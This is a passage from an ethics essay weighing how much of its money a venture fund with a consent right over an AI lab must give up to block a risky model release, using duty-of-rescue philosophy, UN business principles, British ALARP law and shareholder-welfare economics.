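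In one of Barry and Øverland's cases, a traveler arrives at a deserted hospital where a surgeon is caring for a dying child. The surgeon can save the child only by making a serum from a human limb within the hour, and nobody else is there to provide one. Barry and Øverland think the traveler may refuse, although a limb is clearly worth less than a life.

Barry and Øverland argue that the same limit applies to money. In their example, Bob is banking online when he overhears his neighbors, the Smiths, who cannot afford the helicopter and operation that would save their dying son Jimmy. Bob could pay with a click, but he decides not to because it would use up most of his retirement savings. Barry and Øverland think he does nothing wrong. Unger usually explains lenient judgments as distorted by distance or anonymity, but that doesn't apply here, because Bob can see and hear the family and knows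 that nobody else will help.

They accept that Bob should sacrifice his Bugatti, so they need to explain why. They suggest that he took an undue risk by putting his savings into an expensive car and parking it where it could easily be damaged, so he has little right to protect it instead of saving a child's life. They also think people may demand a large sacrifice from someone only if those making the demand are willing to share its cost. If Bob can save a child from an avalanche only by diverting it onto his new house, which he spent most of his savings on, he has to do so only if others will compensate him.

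An investor in an AI lab resembles both versions of Bob. It knew when it bought the shares that the lab's product might turn out to be too dangerous to sell. The undue-risk argument counts against a fund that bet nearly everything on the lab. A diversified fund was more prudent, but it can also bear the loss more easily. The point about sharing costs helps the fund more, because no government or rival investor offers to compensate a shareholder who blocks a release. People who would not contribute a cent to that compensation should be slower to condemn a shareholder who lets the release go ahead.

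Barry and Øverland also sketch an argument that people who didn't know whether they would end up as rescuers or victims would agree on a moderate duty. If the duty were harsher, people would stay away from accidents to avoid it, and victims would be worse off. Similarly, a fund that expected every consent right to bring a ruinous duty might bargain for fewer of them or avoid reading the safety tests. The effect would probably be small, though, because investors want consent rights for ordinary commercial reasons.

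If the lab makes up a fifth of the fund's assets, the fund loses 2% of its total assets, which looks moderate. Barry and Øverland think their principle would require at least as much of well-off people as Singer's suggested standard for charity, which starts at 5% of annual income for those earning $105,000. So although their principle is meant to limit sacrifice, it may require more of a rich investor than a multiplier of 10 does.

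Their examples, however, involve a rescuer who is sure to succeed, while the fund's veto has at best a 1 in 400 chance of preventing a disaster. Barry and Øverland add in their later book, *Responding to Global Poverty*, that the loss required of an agent may be much smaller than the limit if the effort is unlikely to work. They do not say how to adjust the required loss for the odds, and without such a rule Moderate cannot settle the fund's case.

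### Whether lost limbs tell us anything about lost money

*Barry and Øverland on Singer and assistance-based duties* (2019), a reply to the book, questions whether the limb cases show how much a rescuer must give up. Losing an arm is a serious loss, but it is also painful and frightening, so people may excuse the traveler because the act is hard to do. How hard an act is can differ from how much it makes someone lose. Someone who has taken a relaxing drug, for example, might find it easy to sign away his savings, though the loss would be enormous.

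To separate them, the critic imagines Ann, who can save a child only by letting a crocodile bite off her arm. Surgeons will replace it with an equally good artificial one, for a fee. The pain and the fee together are more than a moderate cost, but the critic is inclined to think Ann must jump in, and that she would deserve an excuse if she could not bring herself to do it. In another version, a sorcerer offers Ann's counterpart a changed past in which he has already saved the child and lost the arm, and now has a good replacement, no memory of the pain and a hospital bill. The cost is still more than moderate, but accepting the offer is no longer hard, and the critic thinks the counterpart should accept it.

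If that is right, the limb cases give the fund little defense, because it can withhold consent without any physical suffering. The fund's managers might still find it hard to confront the founders and their own partners. That difficulty might make them less blameworthy, but it would not show that they had no duty to act.

The critic is less convincing about Jimmy. The critic says Bob may keep his savings because Jimmy's parents had a duty to make sure they could pay for his care, and it would be unfair to make Bob pay instead. If Jimmy were an orphan bitten by a spider, the critic says, Bob would have to pay. The fund could make the same argument, since the lab's managers were supposed to make the release safe. But Jimmy did nothing wrong in either case, and neither have the people a dangerous model would kill. If the burden on the fund is unfair, it has a complaint against the managers,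 but that doesn't obviously weaken the victims' claim to help.

The critic also distinguishes how much someone wants a thing from how much it objectively matters. Bob may want to keep his vintage car as much as his home, but losing the home would be worse. This distinction seems a better guide for investors than the example of fingers and legs. Losing a partner's extra return is usually more like losing the car, while losing a pension that pays someone's rent is more like losing the home.

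### Whether the fund is a bystander

Barry and Øverland's limit applies only to people who didn't help cause the danger. They think that someone who pushed the child into the pond must accept a much greater loss to get him out, and hardly anyone disagrees. Lichtenberg (2010) explains in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the "New Harms"* that a person who has harmed someone, even by accident, has a reason to put it right in addition to any reasons a bystander has. She adds that this doesn't show how much stronger the duty becomes. If a bystander already has a very strong reason to help, having caused the harm may add little.

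It is harder to say whether an investor has helped cause the harm, because the lab makes the final decision. In *Responding to Global Poverty*, Barry and Øverland distinguish doing harm, enabling someone else to do it and merely allowing it. They hold that people who enable harm have stronger duties than those who merely allow it, but weaker duties than those who do it. Their examples of enabling include trade that gives governments or private groups the means to hurt people.

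One reason to call the fund an enabler is that its money paid for the chips and staff that produced the model. It also expects to profit from the release. Barry and Øverland think that benefiting from a harm probably also increases how much a person must sacrifice to address it, although they leave that argument for other work. The most important reason is that the lab cannot sell new shares until the fund agrees. By signing the consent, the fund takes a positive step that makes the release possible, unlike a director who could object to a budget but keeps quiet.

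The fund could reply that it financed a lawful business, perhaps years before anyone knew about this model's risks, and that the lab's managers chose to go ahead. It could add that another fund would have invested if it hadn't. An investor who bought shares in the lab from a departing employee gave it no money. Most of what the lab makes may be harmless or useful, and people do not usually blame a bank for every decision a borrower makes.

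These replies have some force, but they apply mostly to the original investment. By the time the fund decides whether to consent, it knows about the danger, and the new money will pay for the release. The fund is less responsible if another investor might have provided the earlier money, but it still bears some responsibility. Barry and Øverland hold that people who contribute to a harm, even knowing they make no difference, have a much stricter duty than people who had no part in it. The fund in the worked example is therefore better described as enabling the release than as standing by. A small shareholder who bought second-hand shares and has no consent right is closer to a bystander, but also has no veto.

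If enabling the harm lowers the fund's multiplier from 10 to 2, its loss counts as 100 lives instead of 500. The fund must then block the release with the 1 in 1,000 risk, provided that the other shareholders' losses do not outweigh the lives saved. As a bystander, it could have allowed that release. The literature does not establish 2 as the correct multiplier, but any multiplier below 5 gives the same answer.

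Some philosophers would go further and say that a person's own losses cannot justify breaking a duty not to harm. The encyclopedia describes a compromise in which these losses count a little. Suppose it is wrong to kill one innocent person unless this saves at least 100 others, but each person may count his own life as ten lives. Nobody could then kill just to save himself, but he might need to save only 90 others if he also saved himself.

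This partly answers Kagan's objection that a multiplier would justify causing harm as well as allowing it. The fund can have a multiplier for rescues and still have a strict duty not to falsify safety tests. According to the encyclopedia, defenders have yet to explain why a loss should count against the duty to rescue but not against the duty not to falsify tests.

A strict enough duty could push the multiplier below 1. Most people think it wrong to take $10 from a stranger to avoid losing $30, which implies a multiplier of less than a third. If the fund's consent were like that theft, the fund would have to block even the 1 in 10,000 release. But few people think driving to the shops for convenience is comparable to theft, even though it puts pedestrians at a small risk. The fund's consent seems to fall between the two, because it imposes a risk, as driving does, but a far larger one.

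### A test for companies with influence over others

Writers on companies and human rights have turned these ideas into practical rules. In *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility*, the legal scholar Stepan Wood (2012) proposes four conditions under which a company must use its influence over someone who is violating human rights, even if it has not contributed to the violation. The company must have a morally significant connection to the wrongdoer or the victims, it must be able to make a difference, its own loss must be acceptable, and the threat must be serious enough.

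Wood was answering John Ruggie, the United Nations' special representative on business and human rights, who had objected that such a duty would wrongly assume that anyone able to help must help. Wood accepts that influence alone does not create a duty. A prosperous Canadian company with no ties to Cambodia does not have to improve the lives of Cambodian children just because it could. But he thinks that ability combined with the other conditions does create a duty, as it does for someone who comes across a person in danger.

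The fund easily meets the connection condition because it partly owns the lab. It can make a difference, although its veto has only an even chance of holding. Wood treats the duty as a duty to try when the outcome depends on other people, so the fund would still have to try even though the lab might work around the veto. A chance of killing a million people seems serious enough, at least if it is 1 in 1,000 or higher.

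The answer then depends on cost. In his introduction Wood refers to an acceptable cost, which could rise with the harm, but in his abstract he refers to a modest one. A loss of $500 million is hard to call modest, although it is only a tenth of one holding. Wood accepts a low limit for the general duty to rescue because that duty binds complete strangers, and the fund isn't a stranger. He also endorses the philosopher Tom Sorell's comparison between a company that invests in a country and a resident, who can't avoid the country's problems as a passing tourist can. An investor with years of access to a lab is in a similar position, so "acceptable" suits it better than "modest".

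Wood also makes the duty a matter of degree. If a full veto would cost the fund too much, it would still have to use its influence in ways that cost little, such as demanding the test results or asking for a shorter delay.

The official standard is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which apply to companies of every size and sector. They are not law, and they leave legal liability to national courts. Under Principle 19, what a company should do depends on how it is involved in the harm. A company that causes a harm should stop. One that contributes should end its contribution and use its influence to reduce the remaining harm as far as possible. If a business partner causes the harm and the company is linked to it only through the company's operations, products or services, the right response depends on the company's influence, the severity of the harm,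 how crucial the relationship is and whether leaving would itself hurt people.

Even companies in the last group are told to use whatever influence they have to prevent or reduce the harm. The official commentary sets no cost limit on doing so. Cost becomes relevant when a company lacks influence and has to consider ending the relationship, which is harder if the partner supplies something essential that the company cannot get elsewhere. If the company stays, it has to keep trying to reduce the harm and be ready to accept the financial, legal and reputational consequences of staying.

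Read literally, Principle 19 would require the fund to use its veto whether it is a contributor or only linked to the release. The fund could hardly call the relationship crucial either, because a stake in a lab is an investment, not an essential supply. This reading is stricter than Wood's test, and probably too strict when the risk is low. The commentary covers potential harms as well as actual ones, but Principle 19 gives no method for weighing a very unlikely harm against a large, certain loss. The standard developed mainly around abuses such as forced labor, where the harm is often already happening, so it is poorly suited to a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe.

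### The British rule on gross disproportion

British safety law weighs risk against cost. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, employers must reduce risks to their workers and other people "so far as is reasonably practicable", as *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from the national regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, explains. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".) The phrase gets its meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death. Lord Justice Asquith held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave the risk alone only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

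UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline industry copy of a draft summary of HSE's position, puts this as a formula. A company may reject a safety measure only if

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor.

The factor starts at 1 and rises partly with the size of the danger. Related draft guidance from UKOPA (2004) calls for greater disproportion when the risks to individuals and society are higher. HSE notes that the courts have given no authoritative list of what makes a cost grossly disproportionate, so the factor is a matter of judgment, like Scheffler's multiplier.

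Scheffler's multiplier increases the weight of the agent's own loss, while the disproportion factor increases the weight of other people's safety, so a factor of 3 has the same effect as a multiplier of one third. The difference makes sense if the disproportion rule is for people who create risks and Scheffler's permission is for people who could prevent them.

At $10 million per life, the costs and benefits of the fund's veto compare as follows.

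| Chance that the release kills a million people | Value of the lives the veto saves | Fund's cost ÷ benefit | All shareholders' cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $250 million | 2 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2.5 billion | 0.2 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | $25 billion | 0.02 | 0.2 |

With a factor of 3, a fund that counted only its own loss would have to block the release at all three levels of risk. If it counted the full $5 billion, it could allow the release at 1 in 10,000 but would still have to block it at the other two levels. The rule also limits what the fund may count as a loss. Under *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance on major industrial hazards, companies should subtract their own savings from the cost of a safety measure.

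The legal basis for the rule is less settled than the formula suggests. According to SHP, a British trade magazine for safety professionals, *Edwards* was a civil claim for personal injury that predates the 1974 Act, but the regulator relies on it to enforce a criminal statute. *Edwards* is still the standard reference. Bampton (2025) uses Asquith's words in *ALARP*, a presentation for occupational hygienists, to explain how careful an employer must be.

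The rule also binds the business that creates the danger, here the lab, and an investor would follow it only by analogy. If the lab itself delayed the release, there would be no workaround to worry about, so in the 1 in 1,000 case the delay would save 500 lives on average, worth $5 billion. The delay would cost shareholders the same amount, which is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A lab that followed the British rule would therefore postpone the release, and a fund that vetoed the financing would be holding the lab to a standard that mine owners have had to meet since 1949.

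## Third view: each investor owes only a fair share

The fund in the worked example may not be the only investor able to stop the release. Scheffler's multiplier and the British rule on disproportion do not account for this, because both compare only one party's loss with the harm. On some philosophers' view, an investor must do its own part to prevent a disaster, but that part does not grow when other investors fail to do theirs.

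### Murphy's limit

In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, Murphy (2000) has little sympathy for the complaint that morality is too demanding, which he thinks mostly defends the status quo. He objects that views like Singer's are unfair to the people who follow them, because they must do their own share and also the share of everyone who doesn't help. Murphy treats helping others as a shared duty of everyone in a position to help. Each person must do as much as they would have to if all the others did their part, and no more.

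Singer discussed a similar case in writing about the Bengali refugees. If everyone in his position had given £5, there would have been enough. Singer thought he had to give more because most people gave nothing, but Murphy would require only the £5.

Suppose five funds each own 10% of the lab, and any one of them can stop the sale of new shares by refusing consent. Four consent and the fifth is willing to refuse, but the lab will challenge the refusal in court, and fighting the case will cost $50 million. If all five had refused, each would have paid $10 million, so on Murphy's view the fifth fund owes $10 million towards the case. If that isn't enough to defend the veto and the others won't contribute, the fifth may consent too, but it should still do what it can within its limit, such as pressing the other four to change their minds.

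The fair-share limit does not reduce what someone owes when nobody else can help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if two people are drowning and only one person can reach them, Murphy's view does not spare him from having to die for them. A fund with the only consent right is in a similar position, because the whole job of blocking falls to it.

The limit also applies only to duties to help. Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain in *Partial Compliance Theory* that for Murphy the duty not to harm binds each person separately, so nobody may harm a stranger on the grounds that others are doing so. A fund that signs the consent enables the release, so it is doubtful that the limit protects the fund at all. The limit better fits a shareholder with nothing to sign, such as one deciding whether to help pay for somebody else's lawsuit.

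### The $20 objection

Suppose two people could save a third person's life by spending $20 between them, and one refuses to pay his $10. On Murphy's view, the other has no duty to pay the full $20 and may let the third person die. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion. The encyclopedia credits this objection to the philosopher Victor Tadros.

The court case has the same structure with larger sums. In the version with a 1 in 1,000 risk, the veto saves 250 lives on average. By not vetoing, the fifth fund would give up that chance to save lives in order to avoid losing an extra $40 million, or $160,000 per life.

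Murphy argues that people who do their part shouldn't suffer because others fail to do theirs. The blog post *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) objects that the people who need help also suffer from that failure, and suffer far more.

Critics disagree about whether Murphy accepts the harshest results. *Fairness and Fair Shares* (Horton 2011) describes two passers-by, Jane and John, who find two children drowning. John refuses to save either, and Horton reads Murphy as saying that Jane, having saved one child, may leave the other. Kugelberg and Stemplowska say that Murphy thinks his principle may not apply to some special emergencies, but that it would apply to repeated ones. Their reading makes Murphy's position more humane in a single emergency like Jane's, but his principle is more likely to apply to investors in AI labs, because the labs produce a new model every few months.

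Kugelberg and Stemplowska add a problem about timing. If ten adults could each save one of ten children from a pond and five of the adults leave, Murphy has to set everyone's share as of when all ten adults were present. But people arrive at ponds one by one, so any starting moment looks arbitrary. Investors also come and go, and if one of the five funds sells its stake a week before the vote, it is unclear whether to split the legal bill five ways or four.

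They also imagine that one adult quickly saves all ten children. Nobody thinks the other nine adults still have to save one each. Other people's actions can evidently reduce what a person must do, so Murphy needs to explain why they can never increase it.

### Taking up the slack

David Miller, who raised the same question about fishing quotas and emissions targets in *Taking up the slack?* (2013), defends the limit differently. He argues that people who shirk are responsible agents, unlike a fallen tree that blocks the way to the pond. He thinks their share therefore remains theirs, and that it would be wrong to pass it to people who have already done their part. Kugelberg and Stemplowska reply that we don't normally refuse to help a crime victim just because the criminal is responsible for the injuries.

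In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, Miller says justice requires each rescuer to do only his share, but that a rescuer sometimes has a further, humanitarian duty to do what others have left undone. He thinks only the duty of justice can be enforced. For example, a person who can't swim may threaten to throw a strong swimmer's camera into the sea to make him save someone, because the swimmer owes the rescue as a matter of justice. As Owen (2018) summarizes Miller's position on refugees, the humanitarian duty holds only if the extra burden is not unreasonable. Stemplowska thinks the duty to do what others have left undone is also enforceable under certain conditions.

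Under Miller's distinction, a government could fairly make the fifth fund pay $10 million but not the other $40 million. But it could still be wrong for the fund to keep the $40 million. Miller largely agrees with Murphy's critics about what morality requires.

Murphy hesitates to call it unfair, in the ordinary sense, to demand extra from those who comply, because the demand applies to everyone equally. Horton disagrees, because a prison warden who breaks his bargain with every prisoner treats them all alike but still unfairly. But unfairness can be slight or serious, and other considerations can outweigh it. Horton concludes that Jane must save the second child, because doing so takes little extra sacrifice. The unfairness objection gets stronger as the extra sacrifice grows, and might be decisive if the sacrifice is large enough.

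Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, thinks the unfairness comes from the people who shirk, and that Murphy and Miller blame the wrong thing for it. If two swimmers should each save a child and one leaves both children to the other, he wrongs the other swimmer as well as the child he should have saved. Finley is inclined to agree with the philosopher Anja Karnein that this unfairness doesn't reduce the other swimmer's duty, but affects what the shirker owes afterwards, which might include compensation.

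This seems the better account, because it lets the fifth fund resent the other four without making the public suffer for their failure. It has two weaknesses. The first is that Finley doesn't say how much slack people must take up. *The limits of nonideal duties* (2024), a partial defense of Murphy, objects that supporters of slack-taking tend not to say where the duty ends. The second is that the account creates a bad incentive. L. Jonathan Cohen, an early defender of fair shares, worried that people would be tempted to do nothing if they knew someone with a more tender conscience would make up the difference. If the fifth fund pays once, for example, the other four will probably expect it to pay again. Finley answers that people who do nothing would still be acting wrongly, but has no answer if the worry is only about psychology.

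### Which investor should act

Even if somebody has to block the release, it may not have to be the fifth fund. Stephanie Collins offers a way to decide who should act in *When Does ‘Can’ imply ‘Ought’?*. She holds that someone is well placed to help if an important interest is at stake, he has a good enough chance of protecting it, and he wouldn't lose too much by doing so. Several people can be well placed at once. The best-placed person is the one whose help would do at least as much good as anyone else's, after subtracting what the helper and the person helped would lose.

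Both have a duty, but the best-placed person's is stronger, meaning that it takes a weightier competing reason to override it. Collins explains this by treating the loss of a better rescue as a kind of sacrifice. Suppose a clumsy swimmer dives in after a drowning toddler and gives him a concussion, when a better swimmer was about to pull him out unhurt. The clumsy swimmer has sacrificed the better rescue. The best-placed person makes no such sacrifice by acting, so there is less reason against her acting.

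Suppose four of the five funds are purely financial investors, while the fifth also sells the lab computing power and would lose that business if it refused consent. The four are better placed to refuse, because they would lose less for the same result. An investor with the same consent right but only 1% of the shares would be better placed still, since it would lose $50 million on its shares instead of $500 million.

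Collins also considers what happens when the best-placed person won't act. Ash has broken his leg, and his housemate Brandy could easily take him to the hospital but would rather watch television. Their neighbor Cara knows nothing will change Brandy's mind. Brandy still has her duty, but Cara now has a strong one too, because she must take Brandy's refusal as given. In the same way, once the four financial funds have signed, the supplier becomes the best placed of those who might still act.

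Collins's cost condition gives the helper little protection. Some losses may be so grave that no benefit makes up for them, but otherwise the benefit to the people helped need only match the helper's loss, which is close to Singer's strong principle. She relaxes the condition mainly by counting together all the rescues a person would have to make. She also sets no minimum chance of success. The more important the interest, the smaller the chance that can create a duty, so a 1 in 4,000 chance of saving a million people could still create a duty to veto.

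An older test, written for investors, also depends on whether anyone else will help. *The Ethical Investor*, published in 1972 by John Simon, Charles Powers and Jon Gunnemann, advised universities on the companies whose shares they held. Its Kew Gardens principle is named after the New York neighborhood where Kitty Genovese was murdered in 1964. Newspapers reported that 38 neighbors saw or heard the attack and did nothing, though later research found this greatly exaggerated. Under the principle, a person's duty to deal with a harm they did not cause depends on how great the need is, how close they are to it, what they can do, and whether they are the last resort, meaning that nobody else is likely to help.

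Murphy holds that the four signatures don't change the fifth fund's duty, but under this condition of the Kew Gardens principle they strengthen it. The condition could also excuse everyone if each of the five funds waited for another to act, as the neighbors supposedly did. A fund can avoid this by asking the other four what they intend to do, which takes almost no effort. If they say they will sign, or don't answer before the deadline, the fund should regard itself as the last resort.

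### How a veto divides its own cost

Murphy's complaint fits charity well, because people who don't give lose nothing. With a veto, though, every investor shares the loss. When the fifth fund blocks the release and the lab loses a tenth of its value, each of the five funds loses $500 million, including the four that signed. A 10% holder bears a tenth of the fall in value, and its refusal can secure the whole benefit.

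Three economists have worked out what follows for shareholders generally. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, model companies that can stay dirty, causing harm *h* to the public, or become clean at a cost *d* that comes out of profits. Each company has *r* equal shareholders. Each shareholder gives other people's welfare a weight λ (the Greek letter lambda), which runs from 0 for someone purely selfish to 1 for someone who cares about others as much as himself. A shareholder votes for the clean option if

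−*d*/*r* + λ[*h* − (1 − 1/*r*)*d*] > 0.

The first term is his own loss, and the bracket contains the harm avoided minus the other shareholders' losses. As the number of shareholders grows, his own loss shrinks towards zero, so anyone with λ above zero votes clean whenever *h* is greater than *d*. The vote therefore produces the best result for society if a majority of shareholders care even slightly about others, but the clean option never wins if a majority are purely selfish.

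The result holds because investors who lose the vote must pay too, just as people pay a tax they voted against. Selling shares in protest doesn't make other investors pay. Broccardo and colleagues find that less scrupulous investors buy much of what the protesters sell, and that protest sales achieve the best result only if everyone cares a good deal about others.

They illustrate the model with a choice the chemical company DuPont faced in 1984. Burning a toxic chemical instead of releasing it into the Ohio River would have cost $19 million and prevented harm worth $350 million, but DuPont chose not to burn it. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of the company, so their share of the cost would have been $3.8 million. The family would have preferred to pollute if their λ was below about 0.01. A small investor with $500,000 spread across the whole stock market would have lost 19 cents. The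 economists stress that the calculation is hypothetical and that they have no evidence the family took part in the decision.

Several of the model's assumptions matter for an AI lab. It assumes that everyone knows the size of the harm, that shareholders vote as if their own vote were decisive, and that an extra dollar is worth the same to them however much they lose. It also assumes that they count both the other shareholders' losses and the harm to the public. At a lab, investors would disagree about the size of the risk, and one investor with a consent right can overrule everyone else, whereas the model requires a majority.

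The formula still shows how the size of a stake affects the decision. The table below uses the riskiest version of the worked example, in which the veto saves lives worth $25 billion and costs shareholders a total of $5 billion. Each row assumes that an investor with that stake holds the consent right. The third column shows how much other people gain, net of the other shareholders' losses, per dollar the investor gives up. The last column adds a $200 million loss that only the investor bears.

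| Investor's stake | Loss on its shares | Others' gain per dollar it loses | The same, with a further $200 million private loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.5 billion | $9 | $8 |
| 10% | $500 million | $41 | $29 |
| 1% | $50 million | $401 | $80 |
| 0.1% | $5 million | $4,001 | $98 |

A 10% holder must be willing to give up $1 to bring others $41, which requires a λ of only about 0.024. (A λ of 0.1 corresponds roughly to a multiplier of 10 in the second view.) In the 1 in 1,000 version, the other shareholders' losses outweigh the value of the lives saved, so no λ is high enough unless rivals gain much of what the lab loses.

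Small holders can also be tempted to veto too readily, because they bear little of the loss. An investor with 0.1% of the shares could block a release with a 1 in 10,000 risk, whose expected harm is small, and lose only $5 million while shareholders as a whole lose $5 billion. Broccardo and colleagues warn that shareholders who count the harm but not what others lose by preventing it will vote for policies that are too aggressive. A veto still has to do more good than harm overall, even if the investor casting it loses little.

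### A loss the blocker bears alone

Suppose the fifth fund also sells the lab computing power under a contract worth $200 million to the fund, and the lab cancels the contract in revenge. The fund loses $700 million in all, only $500 million of it through its shares.

On Murphy's view, the fund has to bear the $500 million loss if the lives saved are worth it. The fund would have lost that money even if all five funds had refused or the founders had delayed the release themselves, so the other funds' failure doesn't add to the loss. The $200 million is different because the fund loses it only by acting alone. Five funds acting together could have split that loss at $40 million each, so the fund is paying $160 million of the others' shares. If the founders had also done their part, nobody would have canceled the contract, so none of the $200 million would be the fund's share.

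The treatment of the $500 million depends on limiting the group to shareholders. If the group included everyone able to contribute, governments would compensate the investors, and each person's fair share might be a few dollars. The narrower group seems right here, because the shareholders would have kept the profit from the dangerous release.

Broccardo and colleagues find a similar divide using economics. Someone has to pay to put a proposal to a shareholder vote, and that cost doesn't shrink as the number of shareholders grows. If it had been $1 million at DuPont, only a shareholder with a λ above about 0.003 would have paid it. They suggest a green fund that pays for proposals by charging all its investors a small fee, so that the cost is shared again.

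Given the $20 objection, the difference between the $500 million and the $200 million cannot be a firm limit. At a 1 in 1,000 risk, a fund that accepted its fair share of $540 million but refused the remaining $160 million would fail to save an expected 250 lives in order to keep a sum equivalent to 16 lives. If rivals gain what the other shareholders lose, so that the veto is worthwhile overall, that refusal is hard to distinguish from walking away over $10, and it is worse at a 1 in 100 risk.

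On Horton's version, the unfair part of the loss can matter when the decision is close. With a multiplier of 3, the full $700 million counts as 210 lives, fewer than the 250 that the veto saves, so the fund must block. If the unfair $160 million counted double, the loss would count as 258 lives, and the fund could refuse. Nobody has shown that unfairness should count double, and on Finley's view it shouldn't count against the duty at all. Even Horton's view would rarely free a fund from the duty to block a release with a 1 in 100 risk.

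The private loss does give the fund a claim on the other four for $160 million. It probably couldn't enforce that claim in court, so the funds should settle the matter before anyone refuses consent. The five could agree to split the private losses of any fund that blocks a release, which would cost each of them at most $40 million in this case. A fund that never proposed such an agreement has a weaker complaint if it has to bear the loss alone.

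## Fourth view: an investor may not spend its clients' money

Most of the $500 million probably belongs to other people, though the first three views treat it as the fund's own to lose. Venture capital funds invest for pension schemes, university endowments and insurers, under agreements, called mandates, that set out what the manager may do with the money. On the fourth view, the mandate also sets the cost limit. The clients hired the manager to earn a return, and he has no right to give up their savings for strangers, even if he would be willing to give up his own.

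### Friedman's argument

The best-known argument for this view is in the economist Milton Friedman's *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), a magazine article about company executives. Friedman argues that an executive works for the owners of the business and should run it as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". If he cuts pollution by more than the law requires and more than benefits the company, he is spending the shareholders' money on a cause he picked. Friedman compares this to a tax. The executive decides whom to tax, how much to take and what to spend it on, although voters did not choose him and cannot remove him.

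Friedman also doubts that the executive would spend the money well. Knowing how to make and sell a product doesn't make someone an expert on inflation, and the executive has no way of knowing how large a sacrifice to impose. A fund manager has the same problem, because skill at picking startups doesn't qualify anyone to judge whether a model helps people make weapons.

Friedman's argument also covers shareholders. He says those who press a company to give up profit are trying to make the other shareholders contribute against their will. By that standard, a fund that blocks a release taxes its clients $500 million and the lab's other shareholders $4.5 billion. Friedman sees no objection to a sole owner giving up profit, because the owner is spending his own money. So a pension manager could breach clients' trust by casting a veto that might be admirable from a billionaire who owned the whole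 company.

Fried and Reiter make a similar complaint about AI labs whose governing bodies may put a public mission ahead of returns. They call the members of those bodies "agents without principals", who decide how much investors must pay for the mission and answer to nobody. But anyone who buys shares in such a lab can find out about the arrangement first, whereas the clients of an ordinary fund have had no warning that their manager might put a mission ahead of returns.

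Friedman relies on governments to deal with the harm. He argues that people who call some problems too urgent for politics have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens. That is a fair answer about causes the public has already debated, but it is much weaker when the danger appears in test results that only the lab and its main investors have seen, because voters haven't heard the argument.

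Friedman's own wording could also permit a manager to block the release. He thinks businesses should make money within the rules of ethical custom, and those rules may forbid exposing a million people to a serious risk of death. But he doesn't say what ethical custom covers, and his pollution example suggests that he meant it narrowly.

### What the clients want

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accept that managers should serve shareholders but deny that shareholders want only money. People buy electric cars and fair-trade coffee at some cost to themselves. They ask why someone who would spend $100 to reduce pollution by $120 wouldn't want a company he partly owns to do the same.

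Friedman would answer that the company should make the money and let the client spend his share on cleaning up. Hart and Zingales think this works only when the harm can be separated from the profit. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines, which people have used in mass killings. Shareholders who dislike the sales could spend their dividends on gun control, but it may be far more effective not to sell the magazines. A dangerous AI release is an even clearer case, since no client could use his share of the profit to undo the deaths. If the fund wanted to give $500 million to a malaria charity, however, Hart and Zingales would side with Friedman, because the clients can make that gift themselves.

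In their model, each shareholder votes as if his vote decided the matter, and feels responsible for the harm in proportion to his stake. He votes for the safer option if

profit lost < λ × harm avoided,

where λ is again the weight he gives to other people's welfare. In the riskiest version of the worked example, shareholders lose $5 billion and the veto saves lives worth $25 billion, so everyone with a λ above 0.2 would vote to block, however small his stake. (The model in the third view gave a 10% holder a threshold of only 0.024, because it counted the whole harm and not just a tenth of it.) As in that model, the harm avoided at a 1 in 1,000 risk is too small for anyone to vote to block.

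Hart and Zingales therefore want managers to ask clients how to vote their shares. Polls cost little, and clients who can move their money could choose between funds with different voting policies. Members of a compulsory pension scheme can't leave, so they should vote on its policy. If clients have no say, managers will either consider only money or impose their own values. When Friedman wrote, households owned 80% of publicly traded shares. By 2017 they owned 27% and institutions owned 60%, which makes the question more pressing.

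A venture fund would find it hard to poll its clients about one AI release. The lab may want an answer within days and treat its test results as confidential, and many of the clients are institutions that manage money for somebody else. It is more practical to ask clients a general question in advance, such as how much of the fund's value the manager may sacrifice to halve a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths.

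Some clients would prefer not to be asked. Hart and Zingales cite an experiment in which between 10% and 25% of households warned of a fundraiser's visit did not answer the door. They also assume that people feel responsible only for decisions they take part in. On that assumption, the clients of an ordinary fund don't feel responsible for a release, because they never decide on it, and the manager thinks he has to consider only their returns. The deaths then don't affect the decision, even if everyone involved would have given them some weight.

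The economists concede that market value may be the best available target when clients' values differ widely, and that a manager could use ethics as a cover for his own interests. Both concessions are better reasons to ask clients what they value and record the answers than to assume they care only about money.

### What the law allows

An investor in a lab may have separate legal relationships with the other shareholders, with the lab if one of the investor's partners is a director, and with its own clients. The relationship with its clients is usually the most restrictive.

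Most American startups are Delaware corporations, and in Delaware merely owning shares creates no duty to the company or its other owners. In *Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC v. Georgetown Basho Investors, LLC*, Laster (2018) quotes an earlier ruling that someone who exploits a contractual right is using his own property, even if he forces the company to react. The fund may therefore refuse consent for its own reasons, including safety.

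A fund partner who sits on the lab's board has a fiduciary duty to the company and all its shareholders, meaning he must by law act loyally and carefully on their behalf. He can't vote simply as the fund's clients would like. But Weiss points out that directors may weigh safety whenever they can plausibly argue that doing so serves shareholders in the long run, and that courts rarely second-guess them.

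In a public benefit corporation, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, the director doesn't need that argument, because he must balance profit against the public purpose anyway. Delaware law also makes him consider the people whom the company's conduct materially affects. But the duty is difficult to enforce. Members of the public can't sue a director for balancing these interests badly, and shareholders generally need to own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The law also protects directors who made an informed and disinterested decision, unless no sensible person would have approved it. Hart and Zingales wondered whether founders could write missions clear enough to enforce.

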